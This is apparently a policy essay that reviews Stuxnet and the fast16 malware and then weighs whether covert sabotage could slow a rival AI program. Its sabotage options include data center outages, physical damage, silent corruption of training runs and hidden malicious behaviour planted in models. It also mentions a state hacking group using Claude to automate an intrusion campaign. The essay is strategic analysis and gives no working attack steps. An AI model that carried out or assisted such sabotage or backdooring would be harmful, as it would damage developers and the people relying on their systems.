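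Albright and colleagues were still careful about the cause, because they could not confirm that Natanz used either of the two brands of power converter that the code checked for. A bad batch of centrifuges in A26 might also have explained the breakdowns, though not why the machines had lasted so long before failing. By then, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had admitted that hostile software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges, but he had not named Stuxnet.

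Over the same months, Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly and stayed at the higher level afterward. Part of the reason may be that, as the table shows, the number of cascades enriching uranium in A26 did not change between November and January, and nearly all the disconnected cascades had been spinning without producing anything. Iran may also have rushed replacement machines to the productive cascades, which would have hidden further losses there.

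The officials' account doesn't match these dates well. Sanger's sources said an attack a few weeks after Stuxnet's discovery temporarily knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but inspectors had recorded the big loss in A26 more than four months before the discovery. The officials may have been describing a separate incident, or they may have attached a well-known number to the wrong attack. Iran did briefly stop enriching at Natanz in November 2010 without saying why, and Albright and colleagues wondered whether it was removing the code.

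Estimates of the delay vary widely. Officials told Sanger that the sabotage had set Iran back eighteen months to two years, close to Langner's figure. The security company Kaspersky Lab thought the delay might have been five years or more. Albright, Brannan and Walrond returned to the subject in February 2011 with a more modest assessment. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that they considered the effect significant but found that Iran had continued to stockpile enriched uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) notes that they thought the attack had slowed the plant's growth in 2010 without delaying the buildup of enriched uranium.

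Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, went much further and argued that the attack may have helped Iran. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and pointed out that enrichment had improved every year, including the years of the attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, she also argued that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, which made another such attack harder, and that it "progress[ed] quietly" while foreign governments believed the program had suffered a major setback.

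Iran's output rose, but this doesn't establish how much it would have risen without the attack, and Barzashka accepts that growth might have been faster. Her claim that the attack benefited Iran overall depends on foreign governments having relaxed, but the UN, the United States and the European Union all tightened sanctions on Iran between 2010 and 2012. Her argument about security is stronger, because an attack is harder to repeat once the victim has survived and studied it.

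Jon Lindsay's 2013 assessment fell between these two. He wrote that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down" in the enrichment rate, in a passage quoted by the Cato Institute. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. Lindsay also disputed the common view that Stuxnet had shown how easily weak states could now hurt strong ones. Two rich and experienced governments had needed several years to do modest harm to a weaker one, which suggested to him that this kind of sabotage mostly makes strong states slightly stronger.

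Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) estimates that the attackers very likely spent much more on the operation than Iran spent on defending and repairing the plant, which counts against the idea that offense is cheap. But it also estimates that each side valued success at about a hundred times its costs, so cost probably mattered little to leaders. Bush and Obama were comparing the program with a war in the Middle East, and even a small chance of a year's delay would have seemed worth the money. The officials who described the operation to Sanger seemed proud of it. The dispute over centrifuge counts may therefore matter less to the next president than it does to scholars.

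### From sabotage to air strikes

Iran replaced its broken centrifuges and kept adding more, reaching about 19,000 installed by the end of 2013. It also built up its own hacking forces. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, an attack that American officials blamed on Iran. Iranian hackers also flooded the websites of American banks with traffic between 2011 and 2013, for which the United States later charged seven men. In a leaked 2013 memo, the NSA observed that the Aramco attack came after a similar one on Iran's own oil industry, and that Iran had shown it could learn from what others did to it. Stuxnet gave Iran an example to learn from and a reason to retaliate, though Iran had other reasons, above all the sanctions, and would probably have invested in hacking anyway.

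The campaign against Iran's nuclear program included killings even while the cyber sabotage was under way. A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi in Tehran in January 2010, around the time Natanz was losing centrifuges, and attackers had killed three more people linked to the nuclear program by January 2012. Iran blamed Israel for the killings.

The largest reduction in Iran's program before the bombing came through negotiation. Under the 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and gave up nearly all of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. The agreement came five years after Stuxnet became public, when Iran had far more centrifuges than before the sabotage, though Stuxnet may have bought time for sanctions to work and for talks to begin.

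President Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Sabotage resumed, this time mostly with explosives. In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and the next April another explosion cut the site's power and damaged centrifuges, as Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes. Between the two attacks, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist Israel considered the head of Iran's past weapons work, reportedly with a remote-controlled machine gun. Two days after the April explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, closer to weapons grade than ever before.

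In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz. The United States joined nine days later, with Cyber Command in a supporting role. A wider war followed in February 2026.

More than seventeen years passed between the first version of Stuxnet and the first air strikes on Natanz. If the aim was to stop Israel from bombing the plant in 2008 or 2010, the operation may have succeeded, but other factors also held Israel back, and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Stuxnet. Bush refused in 2008 to give Israel the bunker-busting bombs it wanted for an attack, the chiefs of Israel's army and foreign intelligence service opposed a strike in 2010, and Obama kept urging Israel to wait. The 2015 agreement then removed much of the urgency for several years.

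Many scholars have nonetheless come to see cyber operations as a substitute for force, an option between diplomacy and bombing. Aanonsen argues that this belief comes largely from Stuxnet and from the academics and officials who drew a general lesson about the purpose of cyber weapons from one unusual operation. The Iranian record supports the weaker claim that sabotage helped leaders postpone a decision about war. Iran still had its engineers and its reasons for enriching uranium, and leaders later faced the same decision again.

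Iraq's nuclear program went through a similar sequence much faster. In 1979 saboteurs, widely assumed to be Israeli, blew up parts for the Osirak reactor in a French warehouse, and Israel bombed the reactor two years later. In Syria, Israel learned of a secret, nearly finished reactor and bombed it without trying sabotage first. That was in September 2007, around the time the first version of Stuxnet was becoming active in Iran. Israel apparently thought it had only months to act in Syria, whereas Natanz would take years to produce enough material for a bomb.

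Bush turned to a cyberattack on Iran's enrichment program after other preventive measures had disappointed him, and before he or his successors were ready to use open force. European negotiators had been trying to stop enrichment since 2003. Foreign intelligence services had also tampered with equipment that Iran bought abroad, and Langner sees Stuxnet as a digital continuation of that work. The case also counts against the expectation that a cyberattack would be the first preventive step.

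### Failures and secrets

Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a version of Stuxnet on North Korea's nuclear weapons program and failed. The operation began in tandem with the one against Iran, according to the Reuters report carried by The Star, *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015). The code would have activated itself on computers with Korean-language settings, according to Fortune (2015), but North Korea's extreme secrecy and isolated communications kept the attackers from getting it onto the machines that ran the program. Natanz was also cut off from the internet, but outsiders had far more chances to reach it than North Korea's program because contractors came and went with laptops and Iran bought much of its equipment from abroad.

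Lawfare cautioned that the report was more thinly sourced than the original stories about Stuxnet. If it is accurate, the most capable hackers in the world tried to sabotage two nuclear programs this way at about the same time but got into only one.

A later American effort against North Korea's missiles is even harder to judge. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in March 2017 that Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program in 2014. Many test launches failed after that, but new missiles often fail without sabotage. North Korea successfully tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017.

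People who study cyber sabotage mostly know about operations that broke something or spread far enough for a security company to notice. If three of ten operations worked, but the public heard of only two successes and one failure, sabotage would seem to work two times in three instead of three in ten. A president's advisers know about more cases than the public does, but agencies have little reason to tell the White House about their failures.

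Operations that worked perfectly might also be missing from the record. Langner thinks nobody would have found the stealthy pressure attack if the noisier 2009 version hadn't contained leftover parts of it. A program called fast16 stayed hidden for much longer. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the first public analysis of the program, dates its main components to the summer of 2005, about two years before the earliest known use of Stuxnet. Someone had uploaded one of the program's files to a public malware database nearly a decade before the analysis, but antivirus products barely detected it.

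Fast16 changed the results of calculations rather than damaging equipment, which makes it the closest known precedent for ruining an AI training run. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed in May 2026 that its targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate car crashes, explosions and similar events. Fast16 altered the programs as the computer read them from its disk. It interfered only with simulations of high-explosive blasts, and in most cases only once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimeter. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and reaches 30 only under the kind of shock that sets off a nuclear bomb.

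Beyond that point, the code gradually lowered the pressure the simulation reported, in one variant toward 1% of the true value. Weapons designers might have concluded that a sound design would fail. The code also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so anyone who repeated the calculation on a second machine would probably have got the same wrong answer. Symantec found tampering rules for up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers had followed their target's updates for years.

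Iran is the likely target of fast16, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. That fits the IAEA's finding in 2015 that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers between 2005 and 2009. The sponsor is less certain. A leaked NSA file listed fast16 among programs that American operators might find in foreign networks, with the instruction "Nothing to see here – carry on." The United States or a close partner may well have built it, but the file shows only that the NSA knew about it and wanted its people to leave it alone.

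Nobody outside the operation knows whether fast16 delayed anything. Symantec points out that a specialist might have noticed that the altered figures didn't fit the rest of a simulation. The attackers seem to have added rules for an older version of the software after rules for a newer one, perhaps because a suspicious user had gone back to the old version. Twenty years of secrecy therefore suggests that the attackers could spoil an important calculation for a long time without anyone publicly accusing them, but it doesn't prove that the sabotage worked. In a Hertie School talk, Lindsay likewise described Stuxnet as part of two decades of mostly discreet campaigns.

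### Who wanted the operation

US Cyber Command did not yet exist when Stuxnet was proposed. The Pentagon ordered the command's creation in June 2009, and it began work in May 2010, several months after inspectors recorded the heavy losses at Natanz. Aanonsen lists it among the agencies involved, but it can only have joined near the end. The CIA had overall responsibility for the operation, which suggests that the government ran it as covert action, with the presidential finding that covert action requires.

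Still, a military organization with an interest in cyber operations did put the idea forward. General James Cartwright, who led Strategic Command until 2007, had set up a small cyber unit there, and Sanger credits him with taking the proposal to Bush together with intelligence officials. The accepted account of who had the idea may have come partly from Cartwright himself. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his conversations with Sanger and another reporter, though he denied being the original leaker.

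Even on that account, Bush had asked for an alternative before Strategic Command offered one, and both he and Obama followed the program closely. The pressure to act against Natanz came from Israel and from civilians like Cheney. Cartwright resembles officers who have an answer ready when a president is looking for one, except that in 2006 he had only an idea. The code took a year or more to build and test, and Bush could wait because Iran was years away from a bomb.

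The change of style in 2009 may be a stronger sign of organizational appetite. Langner thinks that a small group of control-system specialists built the pressure attack, and that it was then taken over by a larger organization centered in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. He speculates that by then the people in charge cared less about secrecy and more about finding out what a cyber weapon could do, and that they may even have seen some benefit in letting the world know. That would be almost exactly the bias toward action that critics of cyber commands fear. But the code shows only that its builders accepted a greater risk of discovery. They might have done so because they had lost their agent inside the plant, or because Israel wanted faster results.

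Stuxnet's effect on American organizations is much easier to see. Langner argues that its most important consequences were in Washington and at Fort Meade, the Maryland base that houses the NSA and Cyber Command, where funding for offensive operations grew quickly after the program began. Bush had to wait while a few agencies improvised a weapon for a single plant, but Obama's successors have had a permanent command whose leaders can cite Natanz as an example of what it can do.

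## Would sabotage slow a rival AI program?

Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, may have delayed Iran's nuclear program by a year or two, but Iran needed many years to reach a bomb anyway. AI companies replace their best models within months, so a delay of a few weeks might matter to a rival close behind. Analysts disagree about whether hackers could cause even that short a delay.

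### The case that sabotage is easy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known argument that sabotage would work, as part of their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might invent weapons that no rival could counter. If it lost control of its AI, everyone else would be in danger too. Because either outcome would threaten rivals, they expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Every government can foresee this, so none should dare to try for a monopoly.

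The last step works only if rivals can disable the project. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is possible, and write of the "relative ease" of sabotage. In their account, a government would begin by spying on the project and then sabotage it covertly, for instance by degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on power or cooling, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, because this would add years and enormous cost and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders.

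Hendrycks and Khoja later gave more reasons why sabotage could slow a rival AI program. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money that its competitors were spending on research.

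Most of these reasons have little to do with hacking. A data center's size and heat make it hard to protect from missiles, and a fragile supply chain helps a government that can stop shipments. Only the lax security bears directly on a covert cyberattack, and a company can improve its security much faster than it can move a data center underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which suggests that hardening can work.

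In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), splits the MAIM argument into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and, if that happened too, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three premises hold.

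The second number, 60%, depends on both China's willingness to attack and the success of the attacks, but Delaney's reasons are nearly all about willingness. It also covers attacks ranging from hacking to assassinations, missiles and nuclear explosions, so an estimate for hacking alone might be much lower.

### Whether an attack could reach enough of the program

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could stop AI development in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. The owner can rebuild a damaged data center or move the training run to another one. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites, which would leave no single place to attack. A government that took the threat seriously could put its most important work in protected facilities. Nobody has shown that an attack on an AI program would work nearly as well as a nuclear warhead, which planners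 can count on to destroy its target.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr repeats the point in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and suggests making such an attack even harder by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the AI industry and adding spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to deter attacks by making its AI industry more resilient.

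A saboteur would probably need to hit fewer than "hundreds" of targets. Many of those would be ordinary data centers that serve customers, while the largest training runs still favor a few very large sites because their chips constantly exchange results. Delaney counts this concentration in MAIM's favor. However, a company that lost its main training site could take over chips that normally answer customers' questions. It would lose revenue, and those sites might lack the fast internal network that a big run needs, but a government that thought its survival was at stake could insist on the switch.

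The RAND critics also doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose its AI program whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was attacked, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection even if no one attacked, and could not spend that money on research. If it hardened its program and refused to negotiate, other states would also learn how aggressive it was.

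Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. This is a reasonable defense of the threat, but it helps a covert saboteur very little, because the state must still know that sabotage is happening or believe that it might. A training run that seems to fail for ordinary reasons deters nobody, so the only benefit of sabotage that goes unsuspected is the delay it causes.

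### Knowing when to act

A saboteur also has to know when a rival is getting close. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why this would be hard. Foreign governments can track chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms and model designs, which they can't observe from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models, some at several sites. Spying on all of them could raise tensions, because the same access would help a rival steal the laboratories' secrets.

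In the article's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. An American attack would use up hidden access and risk retaliation for nothing. The United States could also make the opposite mistake, missing a powerful new model design and doing nothing until it was too late.

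Mazarr thinks there may be no decisive moment to detect. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single training run would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney worry that a leading state could exploit this by advancing a little at a time and never giving its rival a clear reason to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI without human help would be clear enough. David Abecassis, another critic, had warned that this process might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a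 nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Vagueness is less of a problem for a government making threats than for one planning a hidden operation, because the planners have to choose a target and a date. Delaney also considers the proposed red line fuzzy, since AI can take over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. It would also hinder saboteurs, who could spend months preparing to attack the wrong company's data center.

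### An AI program compared with an enrichment plant

In 2010 Iran enriched most of its uranium at Natanz, so hackers who got into one plant could affect nearly the whole program. The American AI industry is made up of competing companies, most with several sites. Stopping the leading company would help the others, some of which might be only weeks behind. To slow the whole country, a saboteur would have to get into several companies with different networks and software.

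Iran also had more centrifuges in stock than it was running. AI companies have little reason to keep chips in a warehouse, because chips are expensive and newer ones soon outperform them. Their spare capacity is mostly chips doing less urgent work.

Saved copies protect an AI program better than anything protected Natanz. During a training run, engineers regularly save the model's current state, so a crash loses only the work done since the last save. They can store those copies, and copies of finished models, in several places. Iran's enriched uranium also survived the sabotage, but Iran could not copy it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives secure backups as one example of how defenders can cap the damage from any cyberattack. A saboteur who wanted to destroy a model would have to reach every copy or spoil the model long before anyone noticed.

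After an attack, a company can restart its software within hours or days, but it might wait many months for a new transformer. Iran made its own centrifuges and replaced the broken ones within months. Few AI companies make their own electrical equipment, so physical damage might delay them longer than it delayed Iran.

Iran's engineers still knew how to enrich uranium after their machines broke, and AI researchers who lost their hardware would still know how they had trained their last model. Silent corruption could do more lasting harm. Researchers might abandon a good training method if corruption made it appear to fail, much as fast16 might have persuaded weapons designers to give up a sound design.

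Delay would do more harm to an AI program than it did to Iran's nuclear program. Iran needed a certain amount of enriched uranium, which would have been just as useful for a bomb two years later. A model that comes out two years late is obsolete, and a company could lose its lead through a delay of even a few weeks. But the saboteurs of Natanz could track their results through the centrifuge counts that inspectors published, and no international inspectors visit AI data centers. Satellites might show a government that a site had shut down, but not that a model was worse than it should have been.

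### Outages, physical damage and corrupted models

Policy papers describe several effects that a saboteur might want. The simplest is an outage, in which the chips stop because something they depend on has failed. The owner notices at once, fixes the problem and resumes from the last saved copy. A small fault might halt a training run for a day, but halting it for months would be much harder.

Physical damage would last longer. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. Edouard and Jeremie Harris spent a year researching the report and visited a large technology company's data center with former special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage. They learned of an attack on one component of an AI data center that would have shut the whole site for months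 if it had succeeded. They also described an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

Repairs could be especially slow for American companies. According to the Gladstone report, China makes most or all of the world's supply of many important data center parts, and customers already wait years for some of them. The report predicts that Beijing will hold back replacements if it thinks the United States is close to superintelligence. China could therefore prolong the effects of an attack just by delaying shipments of parts such as generators.

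The redacted version that Perrigo read left out how the $20,000 attack would work, so outsiders can't judge whether it is realistic or whether it would involve hacking. Comparing the attack's price with that of a $2 billion data center also makes it sound more effective than it would be. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American data centers, and a $2 billion site is a small part of that. If the site held 1% of the country's AI computing power, losing it for a year would be equivalent to the country losing about half a week of AI computing (1% of 52 weeks).

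Corrupting a model is the hardest kind of sabotage to detect and to plan. The developer may waste all the computing it puts into a training run after the corruption begins, so the saboteur gains more the longer nobody notices. But developers test their models during training and would probably find a large fault early, and a fault small enough to escape the tests might be too small to matter.

Delaney points out that a saboteur could hide malicious behavior in a model, or merely claim to have done so. Either might stop the owner from trusting the model with military work. A false claim would take almost no effort to make, and the owner might need months to disprove it. But this would delay the model's use more than its development, and a saboteur who announced an intrusion would lose the secrecy that made a covert operation attractive.

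### How much time a saboteur might gain

In a hypothetical example, a program has 40% of its computing power at one site, and an attack disables the site for six weeks. The program loses the equivalent of 2.4 weeks of its total computing (0.4 times six). If progress depends only on computing power, everything it develops afterward arrives 2.4 weeks late.

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a program delayed by 2.4 weeks (about 0.55 months) could have completed tasks about 11% longer without the attack (2^(0.55/3.6) ≈ 1.11). On the hardest tasks METR used, public models now reach up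 to 27 hours, and a model 2.4 weeks behind would reach about 24.

The next table varies the site's share of computing power and the length of the outage. Each cell gives the delay in weeks, followed by how much further along the program would have been without the attack.

| Share of computing power lost | Two weeks | Six weeks | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 weeks (1%) | 0.6 weeks (3%) | 2.6 weeks (12%) |
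| 40% | 0.8 weeks (4%) | 2.4 weeks (11%) | 10.4 weeks (59%) |
| 80% | 1.6 weeks (7%) | 4.8 weeks (24%) | 20.8 weeks (151%) |

These figures could be too high or too low. If the company gave its most important run all the chips it had left and postponed something else, its best model might hardly be late. But if only the damaged site could handle a run that large, the run would stop for the full six weeks, and the loss would be about 30% instead of 11%. Silent corruption could also cause a larger loss than the outage. If it spoiled a three-month run that used 40% of the computing power, and nobody found out until the end, the program would lose 5.2 weeks, or about 26%.

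Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If China delayed every leading American company by 2.4 weeks, it would close less than a fifth of that gap. China would have to keep 40% of American AI computing power out of action for about seven and a half months to close the whole gap, and for about fifteen months to meet Delaney's test of a six-month delay. The true gap may be wider, since the comparison leaves out models that American companies have not released.

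An American attack on Chinese AI would have a similarly modest effect. A delay of 2.4 weeks would extend a three-month lead to a little over three and a half months. China has fewer advanced chips, so each one it lost might matter more. But Chinese developers could keep learning from American models while they repaired their sites.

A few weeks would matter much more if AI research sped up. If capability doubled every month, the program would be about 47% further along without the same 2.4-week delay than with it. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article makes this argument for MAIM, saying that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability once development accelerates. This is also when a rival would have the strongest motive to act. A delay of a few weeks could then give the rival time to catch up or negotiate, but it wouldn't stop the program.

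A single covert attack would therefore probably gain weeks rather than months. A saboteur could gain months by doing lasting damage at the largest sites or by attacking repeatedly, but victims would be less likely to mistake either for bad luck. Once companies discovered one attack, they would also look for intruders at their other sites. A single operation in an ordinary year seems unlikely to slow an AI program enough to matter. It seems much more likely to matter in a very close race, or if leaders believed they needed only a few more weeks.

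### Speed, intensity and control

Stuxnet illustrates a trade-off between speed, damage and control, which is a general reason to doubt that hackers could cause a long delay quickly and quietly. In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer defines speed as the time from the start of an operation until it has an effect. Intensity, or damage, combines the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the hackers' hold on the target system and their ability to limit the effects to what they intended.

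Hackers face a trade-off among speed, damage and control because they have to make somebody else's system cause the harm. They need time to learn how it works, and if they hurry, they are more likely to make a mistake or get caught. More damage usually requires deeper access to better-protected systems, which takes still more time. Hackers also never fully understand a system that someone else built and can change, so it may do something neither side expected. Maschmeyer (2022) argues in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate* that cyber operations tend to be "too slow, too weak, or too volatile" to have much strategic value.

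Maschmeyer's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russia carried out five major disruptive cyber operations between 2014 and 2018. Four had no measurable strategic value. The fifth, the NotPetya virus of 2017, reduced Ukraine's economic output by about half a percentage point, but only because it spread out of control. Russia's next virus, BadRabbit, was easier to control and did much less damage. In 2022 the hacking group Sandworm adapted code from 2016 to save time in an attack on Ukraine's power grid, but the defenders found it before it could do anything.

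Russia disrupted the Viasat satellite network as its invasion of Ukraine began in 2022. A Ukrainian official spoke of a huge loss of communications, though a source in Ukraine told Maschmeyer there was no evidence that the attack affected military operations. It also cut operators off from their wind turbines across Europe. The attack shows that hackers can hit an important target at a chosen moment, but may hit many other systems too.

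Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer ignores several key factors in concluding that cyber operations have limited usefulness. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but that the operations become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. For a government, stopping a rival from reaching superintelligence would be about as important and urgent as a goal can be.

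The success of sabotage depends on the organization carrying it out as well as the technology. An article in War on the Rocks applies the trade-off to US Cyber Command and finds that the command consistently favors control and intensity over speed. Operations that could help within hours take weeks or months, which the article attributes more to habits inherited from the NSA than to technical limits. Such a command might do well against an AI program it had studied for years but badly against one that suddenly jumped ahead.

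A government could ease the time pressure by preparing early, but it would have to guess which data centers will matter. Two years of preparation is not unusual for a tailored operation, and in that time an AI company may open its largest site, replace its chips and rewrite much of its software. The intruders would have to keep learning the system as it changed. If they waited until an important training run began, they would have only weeks or months, and would probably have to settle for a brief outage or accept a greater risk of disrupting the company's ordinary customers.

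### Whether AI agents would help the saboteur

AI might loosen these limits. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber operations haven't had larger effects because attackers struggle to predict what an operation will do, secrecy rules hinder them, and they don't have enough experts. He expects AI agents, which can pursue a goal with some independence, to help mainly with the shortage of experts. CNAS (2025) similarly notes that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. If agents could do much of that work, a command could prepare faster without giving up as much control, or prepare against ten companies instead of one.

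Recent tests show that AI models have quickly improved at the hacking skills sabotage would require. According to an article in Just Security, the security firm Irregular found that leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late fall. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities available to far more people than the models of 2025 had. The paper's tests did not include defenders who fought back, so they are better evidence of skill than of success against a guarded data center.

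Lohn, who collected arguments on both sides, concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favors attack or defense. An attack has several stages, and if any stage stays slow, so does the whole campaign. An AI agent might find a software flaw in minutes and then wait months for a chance to get into an isolated network. Running many attacks at once would help because leaders need only one to succeed. If each attempt had a 10% chance and the attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. They would also give defenders ten chances to notice, which is a serious drawback in a covert operation.

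Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, thinks that AI helps defenders more than attackers, especially in contests between states, because attackers depend on deception, which AI does badly, and defenders depend on detection, which it does well. Large organizations also have more data for a defensive model to analyze. One of Maschmeyer's examples is a Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation against about 30 targets. The group got into only a few of them, using mostly well-known tools, so an attacker who needed to reach one particular target would probably have failed.

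Maschmeyer's claim that models struggle to produce original work is based on older systems and is hard to reconcile with Irregular's results or with METR's finding that public models can handle tasks of up to 27 hours. The point about detection is stronger, since tests without active defenders can't refute it. Maschmeyer also says the argument holds only if defenders adopt AI as widely as attackers do and fix the flaws it finds, which can take a large organization a long time.

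The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit more than defenders in the near term, because AI shortens key stages of their work. Lohn has also become more worried. In an op-ed summarized in CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), he argues that AI-assisted attackers threaten defense in depth, the practice of layering barriers so that one mistake doesn't expose the whole network.

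AI companies should be better placed than most to defend themselves. They have the strongest models and enough computing power to let a defensive system examine everything on their networks. Lohn notes that intruders must either run small models inside the victim's network or send data to a larger model elsewhere, which might expose them. But companies may not use their advantages. A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that staff had reported a security flaw on an internal channel and the company had left it unaddressed for months. OpenAI said the claims appeared outdated.

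A government that fears falling behind will often have weaker AI than the rival it wants to sabotage. Its hackers would face defenders with better models, perhaps including unreleased ones. If the United States attacked a Chinese laboratory to protect the American lead, its hackers might have the better AI but less reason to use it, because the United States would already be ahead.

Faster hacking could also lead cyber commands to act sooner. Lohn suggests that if defenders use AI to find flaws sooner, attackers will feel more pressure to use their access before they lose it. Having more flaws to exploit would relieve that pressure, and nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger. In either case, a president might have more operations available and still not know how many weeks any of them would delay the rival. The delay depends on the target's backups, spare chips and willingness to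 cut off paying customers, and intruders could learn only some of this from inside the network.

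## Would a covert cyberattack on AI infrastructure escalate?

A president who couldn't tell how many weeks sabotage would gain might still order it if it seemed unlikely to start a war. The fourth premise of the argument is that leaders would think hacking safer than other forcible means, such as sending agents with explosives or firing missiles at a data center. Most research on cyber conflict supports that belief. But nearly all of it concerns losses the victim could tolerate, and a leader who expects AI to decide the country's future might not tolerate losing a training run.

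### Why sabotage looks safer

A hidden attack lets the victim choose whether to respond. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that Washington knew and kept quiet, partly because public anger might have forced it to widen the war. A government whose leading AI company lost a training run to hackers could likewise blame a technical fault, which it couldn't do after a missile strike on a data center.

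Keeping quiet about an attack can sometimes help prevent escalation even after a bombing. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 but did not admit it for more than ten years, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. But the site was in a remote desert, and Syria wanted to keep the reactor secret. An attack on a large AI data center would be harder to hide because the site is conspicuous and the owner's customers would notice.

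Cyberattacks also kill very few people. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Borghard and Lonergan (2019) knew of no report of a cyberattack directly killing anyone in more than thirty years. To estimate how many people a severe attack might kill, they looked at Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in the United States in 2012, some for weeks. About 50 people died because of the outages.

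President Trump seems to have weighed deaths in this way in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. He called off air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but let a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems go ahead. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that Iran did not respond with violence. Iran had also responded to Stuxnet mainly by hacking.

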